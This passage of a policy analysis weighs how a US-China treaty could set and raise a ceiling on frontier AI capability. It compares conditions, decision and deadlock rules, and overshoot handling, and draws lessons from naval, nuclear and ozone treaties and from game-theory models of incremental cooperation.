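- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a state that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out.
- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

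Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict, because progress in safety research is hard to define unambiguously. Finke ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care more about the other three.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
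|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

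The grades are Finke's own judgements, and one is inconsistent. Finke rates the precedent for an agreement with no condition as low in the discussion but medium in the table.

Finke does not add up the grades, but doing so shows that the best condition depends on how the criteria are ranked. If high earns three points, medium two and low one, and the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points, the absence of incidents comes second with 21, and a fixed term gets 19. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed term scores highest. Two governments that accepted every grade could still choose different conditions because one was more afraid of AI and so ranked the criteria differently.

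### The conditions compared

States can easily verify that a fixed term has ended, but this doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Companies that expect the limit to expire can spend its last years preparing to scale up quickly once it does, and everyone who wants to influence the decision knows when to apply pressure.

Finke treats expert consensus as one way of judging preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, so it has no row of its own in the table. The parties could appoint a council and raise the limit only with its approval. Much would depend on the question they asked it. If the council had to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, a government might disagree with its answer or care more about mass unemployment. A government that foresaw this would feel that foreigners would be deciding its policy, and might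 not sign.

The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Finke sketches several candidates, including mathematical guarantees about an AI system's behaviour and a complete, intelligible account of what produces its outputs. Many developers think such guarantees are unattainable, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure such an account.

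Resistance to misuse is easier to test, but a good result can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded within five days. A relaxation condition based on the first result would have raised the limit too early. Finke does not recommend any particular condition and considers none of them sufficient alone.

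The absence of incidents is easy to check but is weak evidence for raising the limit, since models above the limit could be dangerous even if those below it are harmless. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit from rising could also cause an incident on purpose. Finke cites a database of 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a condition of no incidents would probably never be met. Incidents seem more useful as a reason to delay a step than as the main test for taking one.

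MIRI's draft lists creating a cautious, globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting its restrictions. Finke doubts that states would want to build an institution that might become powerful compared with any one of them. If the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limit in place by staying out. The project would still have to decide when its own work was safe.

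### Five years, then a new decision

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the parties have to accept them. If the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke adds that a chosen subset of the parties could approve the conditions if unanimity seemed too unlikely.

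The limit applies from the start, so this approach gives researchers time without requiring governments to know now what would make AI safe. It suits a moving ceiling less well, because one that rises several times in five years needs a usable test long before the organisation finishes its work. The governments could begin with safety cases and replace or tighten them once that work is done.

Finke would also let a party leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outside state has obtained enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be free of the treaty before that state catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier data centre in about four. Four months is short for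 a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

Scher and colleagues want a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and after leaving it could still face military action if it pursued superintelligence. The proposals differ because Finke mainly fears that members will be bound while an outsider advances, whereas Scher and colleagues fear the state that leaves.

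Four months' notice seems too short for a ceiling between the United States and China. At the recent rate of progress, AI could gain about five index points in that time, and a government could prepare its departure before giving notice. Finke's calculation assumes that the parties cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in compute. Plan A puts the supply of new chips under joint control, which removes much of the reason for a quick exit. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

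### Who decides

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China form an executive council that acts only by consensus, so any change needs both states' agreement. A technical body under a director-general proposes new thresholds and tests models trained below the limit to check whether the thresholds need revising. The council appoints the director-general for four years and can recall them, and either state can veto the body's decisions.

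The one exception is that the director-general can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. This is useful when an unexpected discovery makes the current limit too loose, because the tighter limit applies while the governments debate it.

A council of experts could decide faster than two governments and would probably understand the evidence better. But if each state appointed half the members, the council could split along national lines, and neither state would want an outsider to cast the deciding vote. Experts would be more useful as advisers who say publicly whether the evidence meets the agreed conditions. A government could overrule them, but it would have to explain why.

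Plan A leaves more to regulators and politicians. National regulators and outside assessors examine companies' safety cases, and disputes they cannot settle go to the two presidents. According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries would eventually join as observers with almost no voting power, and receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

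### What happens if they disagree

The rule for what happens in a deadlock may matter more than which body decides, because a state that prefers the default outcome can get it by rejecting every proposal.

| If the two states cannot agree | Example | Whom the default favours |
|---|---|---|
| The limit stays | MIRI's draft | The more cautious state, or one that is catching up |
| The agreement lapses | Finke's recommendation | The state that expects to win a race |
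| The limit rises on schedule | The nine-month rule for AI research | The state that wants to move faster |

Suppose the United States has reached the ceiling and China is seven months behind. If the limit stays until both agree to raise it, China can block the next step for seven months and catch up. It can also trade its consent for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. If the agreement instead lapses when they fail to agree, the United States can wait for the deadline and resume the race with more chips and better models. If the limit rises on a schedule, the state that is ready to train at the next level has the advantage, because the other cannot stop a step without its consent.

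Leaving a compute limit unchanged is not always cautious, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable AI with the same compute. Holding capability steady would then require lowering the limit, which a state that wanted faster progress could veto. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research would partly avoid this problem.

The default should therefore hold capability steady. The treaty could schedule cuts to the compute limit, based on the best estimate of algorithmic progress, that would apply unless both states agreed to change them. The technical body could tighten the limit quickly if tests showed faster progress than estimated, but only the two governments together could loosen it. Either state could still hold up a step for its own advantage. That seems the smaller danger, because delaying a step means losing months of benefits, while a step taken too early may be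 impossible to reverse.

### How large a step should be

Plan A aims to keep progress at a "more historic pace", according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Index scores have recently risen by about 15 points a year. Raising the limit by 60 points would allow about four years' progress at that rate. The table shows how many nine-month steps the governments would need to do this, and how far a model would exceed its predicted score if it gained 30 per cent more than expected.

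| Size of step | Number of steps | Total time | Excess over the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12 | 9 years | 1.5 points, or about five weeks' progress |
| 10 points | 6 | 4.5 years | 3 points, or about ten weeks' progress |
| 20 points | 3 | 2.25 years | 6 points, or nearly five months' progress |

Small steps limit how much any one increase can surprise the governments, and give them more chances to stop, but they could also deadlock at any step. If they had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each step in time, their chance of completing three steps without a deadlock would be 73 per cent, falling to 53 per cent for six steps and 28 per cent for twelve. Companies would lobby before each decision, and each government could attach new demands.

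Ten-point steps come closest to the historic pace and would take about as long as Plan A allows for reaching expert level. To keep that pace with five-point steps, the governments would have to complete the whole procedure for each step in four months. METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic alone, and an assessment of that length would leave about six weeks for the decision, the training and everything else. Measurement error is another reason to avoid very small steps, although such steps may reduce the temptation to cheat.

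The steps do not all have to be the same size. Large steps are more acceptable while models are clearly unable to cause a catastrophe. Smaller, slower steps make more sense near expert level, where tests are less reliable and safety depends on control. They would also give the governments time to learn from each new model before approving the next.

A small increase in compute could still bring a large increase in capability, because a new training method might produce a jump independently of compute. MIRI's list of approved methods would help if the technical body added a method only after testing it at several smaller scales. Companies could then base their predictions on experience with the methods they planned to use.

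### When a model overshoots

In the nine-month example, the model has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above 180 if the company's prediction is sound. Over six steps with the same odds, the chance of at least one overshoot is about 26 per cent. If the true uncertainty is twice what companies believe, these chances rise to about 20 and 75 per cent. A moving ceiling therefore needs a plan for overshoots even if everyone is honest.

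Tests during training may catch the problem early. If the model scores 178 halfway through, inspectors can stop the run before it passes 180. They might still miss an ability that appears late or that their tests do not bring out. If the finished model is above the ceiling, limiting further training is no longer enough. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well. The same applies to a model that can automate much of AI research.

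Deleting a model that overshot the limit would be the safest response, but then nobody could study why the prediction failed. The governments could encrypt it, give each state half of the key, and allow only agreed tests. If later evidence showed that the model was safe, they could release it as part of another step. Until then, the developer's country would not gain from the overshoot, which removes one reason to overshoot deliberately.

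A rollback of this kind cannot make researchers forget what they learned. They may know which change caused the jump and be able to repeat it with less compute. The governments would have to lower the compute limit for companies in both countries to account for the new method, and restoring the old limit, as in the example, might not be enough.

Governments could also check companies' predictions over time. If a company is right that only 5 per cent of its models will exceed the predicted range, the chance of three or more doing so in ten runs is about 1 per cent. A company with that many misses is either bad at forecasting or predicting low on purpose, and inspectors could require a wider safety margin for its next model. With only a handful of large runs in each country, however, it would take years to build such a record.

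### Does Plan A have a decision procedure?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's plan is only half a deal, because it details how the two states can watch each other and destroy each other's compute but gives almost no detail on how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to destruction.

In the post's example from the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI system keep learning on the job. This would have enormous economic value, but the safety cases of the time depend on studying a model before people use it, and they would no longer hold if the model picked up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators and outside assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until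 Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

The critic objects that states sign agreements so that their disputes are not settled by raw power, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute system. Neither government would want to put much of its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how disputes would be resolved. There is also little reason to expect bargaining strength to produce wise decisions about safety. The critic suspects that the authors left the procedure out because any rule acceptable to Washington would be unacceptable to Beijing.

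An AI Futures Project author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author invited critics to propose something better than power politics. Even if governments had to improvise case by case, research transparency and the threat to each other's compute would significantly improve on the present.

The critic answered that the lack of structure would make leaders reluctant to sign. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, and each side knows the other can detect it too. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who often disagree. A leader might then suspect that the other side would destroy the data centres for some unrelated reason.

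The critic is right that this is a serious gap, but probably too pessimistic about filling it. MIRI's draft shows that a simple rule is possible, under which the limit changes only if both states consent. This rule would not help them determine whether continual learning is safe, but they would know that the limit stays in place while they disagree. Some defenders of MIRI's approach would leave the details to later officials, who will know more about AI. That is reasonable for the scientific tests, but a government needs to know the default before it signs.

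### When officials explain the evidence away

Even a good procedure depends on people who are willing to act on bad news. In an appendix on how the plan could fail, Plan A describes regulators who defer too much to companies, decision-makers who approve safety cases because they want the project to succeed, and a leader who decides to race ahead and dares the others to stop him. In these scenarios the monitoring works, but those in charge find reasons to ignore what it shows.

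Giving each government a veto helps when one sees a danger that the other misses, but it offers little protection when both are too optimistic. In Plan A's scenario, higher ceilings bring enormous economic growth, so leaders in Washington and Beijing may both be tempted to accept a weak safety case.

One proposed remedy is for officials to commit in advance to standards of conduct, such as reporting uncomfortable findings and correcting their own mistakes. That could help honest officials resist pressure, but it is hard to enforce against the leader in Plan A's appendix. Written stopping rules would be firmer. If the governments agree before training that a score above 180 or a successful escape in a containment test blocks the release, nobody can credibly claim later that the result was never meant to matter.

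The two presidents could still agree to change the rules. Outside assessors should therefore be free to publish whether a model has met the rules without either government's permission. Plan A's research transparency would let scientists elsewhere check the assessors' reasoning. The presidents could still raise the limit if a model fell short, but they would have to override their own test in public.

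## Earlier treaties whose limits could move

States have agreed before on limits that could later change under set rules. These agreements are closer precedents for a moving ceiling than bans are, because the parties had to decide in advance what would justify a change.

| Agreement | Limit on | What could move the limit |
|---|---|---|
| London Naval Treaty, 1936 | Size of battleships and their guns | An outsider's refusal to join, or an outsider's oversized ships |
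| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Centrifuges and uranium enrichment | The calendar |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | A decision of the parties |
| START, 1991 | Long-range nuclear weapons | A timetable of cuts |

### Battleships in a fixed ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning more battleships than they could comfortably afford. In Washington in 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The first list of American ships to scrap includes 28 ships, 13 of them still unfinished.

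The signatories relied on each other's reports of when they began a ship, how large it would be and when it was complete, and nobody had a right to inspect. They agreed on a common unit, "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea without its fuel. Governments that set a ceiling in index points would likewise have to agree on exactly how to run the tests.

Changing a limit required a conference and the consent of every party. The treaty provided for one such conference after eight years, to consider technical developments. At the recent rate of about 15 index points a year, AI would gain about 120 points between reviews eight years apart.

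The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, and navies soon competed to build more of them. A treaty signed in London in 1930 added limits on total cruiser tonnage and an "escalator clause". If shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened one signatory, that signatory could exceed its limit, and the others could then raise theirs in proportion. American officials never settled whether the United States could answer another signatory's new light cruisers with heavy ones. Navy Secretary Adams thought it could, but Admiral Pratt and Senator Reed disagreed. The same argument could arise over AI if one side asked for more chips to serve customers and the other wanted to respond with chips for training.

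Japan came to resent its smaller share. In December 1934 it gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Washington treaty, which under the treaty's terms ended it for everyone two years later. Japan then proposed a common upper limit for all navies, and left the next conference in January 1936 when the others refused. A moving ceiling would at least avoid this grievance, since it is the same for both sides.

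### The escalators of 1936

The United States, Britain and France signed a new naval treaty in March 1936 without Japan. It limited the size and armament of individual ships but no longer limited total tonnage (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, called this gap and the missing signatures of Japan and Italy regrettable but unavoidable (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936).

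The limit on gun calibre fell to 14 inches, but it would return to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Early that year a telegram in the US State Department archives listed Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union among the states that had agreed, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan objected to limiting the quality of ships without limiting their number, according to a telegram from the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1937). The objection made sense for a navy that expected to have fewer ships than its rivals. A country with fewer AI chips might likewise object to a ceiling on models without a limit on the number of chips.

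Japan, which was outside the treaty, finally declined the 14-inch limit on 27 March, the British foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1937), and its refusal raised the limit for everyone. In June the United States again asked the naval powers whether they would keep to 14 inches, then gave its new battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had already begun two ships designed for the lower limit, and these kept their 14-inch guns, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. A state that prepares early for a strict limit can end up worse off when the limit rises.

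The limit on tonnage had a different trigger. If a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a battleship over 35,000 tons, any signatory could announce that it needed to exceed the limit too. The signatories would then consult to keep the increase as small as possible. After three months, each was free to exceed the limit unless they had agreed otherwise.

By February 1938 there were "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized Japanese battleships, the British foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1938). A member of Parliament mentioned 43,000 tons. Japan refused to give details and replied that it was illogical to assume a state was building forbidden ships because it supplied no information (Papers Past, *Details Refused*).

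The signatories could not prove that Japan had a ship over the treaty's limit. On 8 March, Hull (1938) cabled London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one, and a French diplomat said much the same. Hull argued that Japan's refusal to provide information was itself a threat to American security, although the clause that let signatories exceed the limit required an actual ship over it. The United States invoked the clause a few weeks later. According to Papers Past's *Naval Force*, France would keep to the limit unless another European power exceeded it.

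Hull had at first wanted no upper limit. In May Washington told the British that 45,000 tons was the lowest figure it could accept, and that otherwise the parties should recognise that they had failed to agree. On 30 June Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol at 45,000 tons. According to Hansard, this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on. Because without an agreement there would be no limit, the state that wanted the largest ships could set the number. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped others in Europe would too.

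The new limit was still far too low to match Japan. *Yamato*, which Japan had begun the previous November, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on the same day, while it was building *Bismarck*, which it had declared as 35,000 tons but which displaced more than 41,000. Self-reporting had failed with both Japan, which was outside the treaty and reported nothing, and Germany, which lied about the size of its ship.

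Some of this carries over to AI. A treaty could make a refusal to admit inspectors a trigger in itself, so that nobody has to prove what they would have found. But the escalator's central idea transfers badly. A larger battleship helped protect its owner against other large battleships, but if the danger is that people lose control of AI, responding to one system above the ceiling by building a second adds to the danger. An escalator makes sense only for the risk of falling behind, and members of an AI treaty would probably need to cut off an outsider's supply of chips before they considered raising their own limit.

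The 1936 treaty has an article, presumably written with naval treaties in mind, under which none of its provisions "shall constitute a precedent for any future treaty".

### Iran and the calendar

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set limits that would loosen on fixed dates. Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, that for ten years it would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations. A bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. In return, the powers lifted economic sanctions.

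International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors checked the limits on site, and some of their monitoring was to outlast the limits. They would monitor the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. This is a useful model for AI because the most dangerous time may come just after a large increase in the ceiling, and inspectors should still be counting chips then.

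A calendar has the weakness Finke found in fixed terms, because a date can arrive even if the danger has not passed. One stage of the deal did include a test: some remaining sanctions would end after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The test could therefore bring the date forward but not delay it. A moving ceiling would need the opposite rule, under which the limit rises only when the date has passed and the evidence is good enough.

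The Iran nuclear deal took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew in 2018. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists the Trump administration's objections: the nuclear restrictions did not go far enough, and the deal covered neither Iran's ballistic missiles nor its part in regional conflicts. Some critics also doubted that inspectors would detect secret work. But IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew, and it kept complying for a while afterwards. As American sanctions intensified, Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

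Even when good inspections show that a state is complying, the next government on the other side may decide that the bargain isn't worth keeping. Scott Alexander uses the Iran deal as a warning about short-lived agreements, and on this point the comparison is fair. It is weaker in another respect, because only Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The United States could leave, and the limits it cared about would stay in place until Iran chose to respond. If the United States left a shared AI ceiling, China could also race from the first day.

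The negotiators also found a way to avoid deadlock. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the others could not stop it from restoring sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. A default that favours the accuser this much works when only one side is under suspicion, but two equal parties could each use it to end the agreement at any time.

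### Changing a limit without a new treaty

The first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, committed states to research but set no limits. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century.

Article 2 of the protocol allows the parties to adjust these limits without a new ratification. A proposal has to circulate six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds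 only the states that ratify it.

The parties used this power quickly. In 1990 they replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. In practice they have acted by consensus.

The two-thirds voting rule would do little for the United States and China, since with only two voters it requires both to agree. Avoiding fresh ratification would matter more, because an American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and a ceiling that needed Senate approval at every step would hardly move. The treaty could define the ceiling and the procedure for changing it, then leave the number to adjustments, which need no new ratification. Limiting a new quantity, such as the compute used to run models, would still need an amendment.

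Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have tightened limits as scientists learned more, so they are a better precedent for lowering a compute limit as algorithms improve than for raising a capability ceiling. A party that objects to a higher AI ceiling is also unlikely to accept being outvoted, because it may fear for its survival, whereas a party that objects to a tighter CFC limit loses some business.

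Countries report their own production and trade under the protocol, and international inspectors do not routinely visit factories. Air measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although production should have ended everywhere by 2010. Air samples from South Korea and Japan then helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. A secret training run releases nothing that a foreign laboratory could measure in the air, so the nearest equivalents are its electricity use and heat.

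Finke also notes that the ozone layer thinned slowly and at a roughly steady rate, so states could spend two years on research before they accepted any restrictions. AI, by contrast, has been improving exponentially, so Finke would not allow such a delay.

### Inspection between nuclear rivals

START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, lowered each side's limits in three phases over seven years, to 6,000 warheads and a combined 1,600 missiles and bombers. The phases let each side see whether the other had met one limit before it had to meet the next. New START, which took effect in 2011, reduced the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads.

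The two sides exchanged lists of their weapons and checked the lists by satellite and on-site inspection. Under START, inspectors from the other country stayed at certain missile factories day and night and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item. New START dropped this permanent presence. Wasil and colleagues suggest this was because it was expensive and the two states trusted each other more by then. A joint commission handled disputes by consensus. The commission and ordinary diplomacy settled the disputes that arose under START.

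Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear arms control. They detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted, such as developing a banned type of missile. Weaker systems did worse. The IAEA originally concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting, governments gave the agency much stronger powers. An opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Inspectors who see only monitored data centres would likewise miss secret ones.

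New START also shows that inspections can end while the limits remain. The United States and Russia paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance for the first time under the treaty. Russia suspended its participation the next month, with President Vladimir Putin citing Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Both states said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could now fully confirm what the other was doing. The treaty expired in February 2026.

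A war elsewhere ended these inspections without any dispute about warheads, so a quarrel over Taiwan or trade could end AI inspections in the same way. The inspectors' knowledge would become useless much sooner, however. Three and a half years passed between Russia's refusal and the treaty's expiry. If AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase about 65-fold in that time, and the inspectors' last count would cover less than 2 per cent of the chips. An AI treaty would therefore need a rule for what happens to the ceiling as soon as inspections stop, and the safest rule would freeze it within weeks.

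### Ships, warheads and models

A battleship was easy to see at sea and took years to build. The Washington treaty's replacement tables allow three years from keel to completion. The three months of consultation under the 1936 escalator were short by comparison, but a company might complete an entire training run in that time. Warheads are smaller than battleships, but they sit on missiles that satellites can find and inspectors can count. A trained model is a file, which someone can copy without anything going missing. Chips are easier to count, but the same stock of chips becomes more useful each time an algorithm improves, so a ratio like the Washington treaty's 5:5:3 would be much harder to define for AI.

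Ships and warheads also do not help to design their successors. A navy that secretly built one battleship too many gained only that ship, and its rivals could build their own in response. Inspectors of nuclear weapons could usually take their time over an ambiguous finding. But a state that trains a model above the ceiling may use it to develop the next one faster, so each month of delay in detecting the breach does more harm than the last.

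Scholars disagree about how much these differences matter. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale training would pose no worse problems than those states managed in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting chips at or below the cost of inspections against nuclear proliferation. But this depends on methods that protect private data, and Baker thought in 2023 that states would pay less for AI verification because they gave AI security a lower priority. Wasil and colleagues also note that the United States rejected one proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose companies' proprietary information. AI companies have more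 to lose from such exposure.

They also differ on how easily a state should be able to leave. Finke argues for sometimes omitting a withdrawal clause, based partly on the Washington treaty, which Finke considers a relative success even though several parties broke it in spirit or outright. Later treaties let states leave over "extraordinary events", and North Korea used such a clause to quit an agreement on nuclear weapons, as the United States did to quit one on missile defence. The naval record only partly supports Finke. States could suspend the Washington treaty in wartime but could not lawfully leave it before the end of 1936, and Japan left at the first opportunity.

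Baker and Finke also give different advice on where to start. Baker recommends an incomplete system now, with powers that governments can extend quickly when they want to, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Finke recommends binding limits from the first day. Nuclear inspection developed slowly, as the superpowers relied on satellites in 1972 and accepted regular on-site inspections of missiles only in 1987. Governments that expect AI to become dangerous within a few years cannot take 15 years to make the same progress. They could move faster by opening a few data centres to trial inspections before they agree on any ceiling, so that training inspectors does not delay the first limit.

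## Why small steps might hold between states that distrust each other

No court or police force could make the United States or China keep to a ceiling. Each will stay below it only while that looks better than cheating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better still by cheating while the other cooperates. Players who meet only once will both cheat. If they expect to keep meeting, each can punish cheating later, and even a selfish player may choose to cooperate. Small steps are meant to replace one large gamble with a long series of smaller ones, so that each side can respond at later steps if the other cheats.

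### Dividing a large promise

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the basic argument in the 1950s. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) included silent bargaining, in which adversaries only watch and interpret each other's behaviour. The Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on his work describes his example of two trucks loaded with dynamite meeting on a road wide enough for one. Each driver wants the other to give way, but any agreement is better for both than none.

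Schelling also imagined two people who each promise a million dollars to charity if the other gives the same. Whoever pays first may be cheated, so neither pays. If they split the sum into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one payment. He thought threats could be divided in the same way. *Escalating games* (Dubovik and Parakhonyak, 2018) quotes his argument that someone who makes a series of small threats can carry out the first few to show that the rest are serious.

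A treaty that went straight from today's models to expert level would require each government to trust the other over the whole distance. Under a moving ceiling, each risks one step at a time and can refuse the next if the other cheats. This is harder with AI than with the payments Schelling's donors make, because a government can't see whether the other has complied as donors can see whether a payment has arrived, and the last step is worth more than the first.

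### Concessions that carry information

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile states to begin cooperating without a treaty, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state announces a small concession, makes it on schedule, and invites the other to respond in kind. If the other does, the next concession is larger. If the other takes advantage, the first state retaliates just enough to restore the balance, then may try again. Throughout, the first state keeps enough strength to survive a betrayal. Osgood assumed that much of the hostility came from fear and misperception, so that friendly acts could reduce it, and he did not prove that GRIT would work against a rival that really does want to win.

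*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recommends first steps like these for AI, such as crisis hotlines and sharing incident reports. Such measures can start small and grow into formal rules, which helps when trust is low.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd later modelled states that do not know whether the other wants security or advantage. In his model, a concession reassures the other side only if a state that planned to cheat would be unwilling to make it. Small steps can fail this test. A government preparing to exceed the limit gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, so its agreement reveals little about its intentions. A good first step is small enough that a state can survive the other side's cheating, but demanding enough to deter a state that plans to cheat. Opening a large data centre to inspectors might qualify,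 because any state that does so gives up some secrecy, and one that planned to cheat also loses a place to do it.

The economics paper *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a similar partnership. Two partners who are unsure of each other set the stakes together and separately decide whether to cooperate or betray. The stakes start small and grow. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that in the most efficient arrangements each partner soon learns what the other is like. Two cooperative partners can succeed however pessimistic they were at the start.

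A rough calculation, much simpler than Watson's model, shows why a government that doubts its rival might still take a small first step. Suppose it sees only a 10 per cent chance that the rival is sincere, and values a lasting partnership at 10 units. Its expected gain from a first step is 1 unit. It has a 90 per cent chance of being betrayed, so it can accept a loss from betrayal of up to about 1.1 units. At a 1 per cent chance of sincerity, it can accept about 0.1. Some stake is always small enough, provided that a betrayal soon comes to light, but a secret AI project might stay hidden through many steps.

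Small steps have a little experimental support. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) let people commit in small increments to paying for something that benefited the whole group. One of their two experiments provided evidence that this can raise contributions. This result supports the psychology of small steps, but it is only weak evidence of how governments that fear for their survival would behave.

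### Steps that nobody can take back

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, examine cooperation that can only increase. They mention disarmament as an approximate case, because a state may find it hard to rebuild complex weapons once it has destroyed them. Neither side can punish cheating by withdrawing past cooperation, so it can only withhold future increases. Full cooperation at the start is therefore impossible, because neither side would have anything left to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas prove that any cooperation must keep rising without ever reaching its limit.

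In their example, cooperating at level c costs a player c²/2 and gives the other player c, so both would do best at a level of 1. Each values a payoff in the next period at 80 per cent of the same payoff now. The best path they can sustain starts at 0.4, and each later level follows from the one before:

cₜ₊₁ = 0.4 + cₜ²/1.6

This gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62, approaching 0.8. The players never reach full cooperation, which is 1, because near that level a further increase brings almost no joint benefit, while each player would still gain substantially by holding back. Unlike in Watson's model, the first step is the largest.

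Staying below a capability ceiling is easier to reverse than disarmament. A state that catches its rival cheating can resume training, and this threat gives both states a reason to comply from the start. But nobody can take back a published algorithm, so Lockwood and Thomas's result applies best to research transparency. It suggests that the two governments should not reveal everything at once. Each government can also withhold its agreement to a higher ceiling, but it loses this leverage when the ceiling stops rising, as it does for years under Plan A.

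Lockwood and Thomas describe another reason for going slowly, from the trade literature. States can easily reverse tariff cuts, but early cuts may change their economies so that breaking later agreements becomes less attractive. Early steps in an AI agreement could have a similar effect if governments used them to build better inspection systems before the stakes grew.

### A simple test of whether compliance pays

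The following model is only an illustration. A state that complies gets v each period. A state that cheats gets v + g each period until the other side detects it, which happens with probability p each period. After that, both states get nothing. A payoff one period later is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now.

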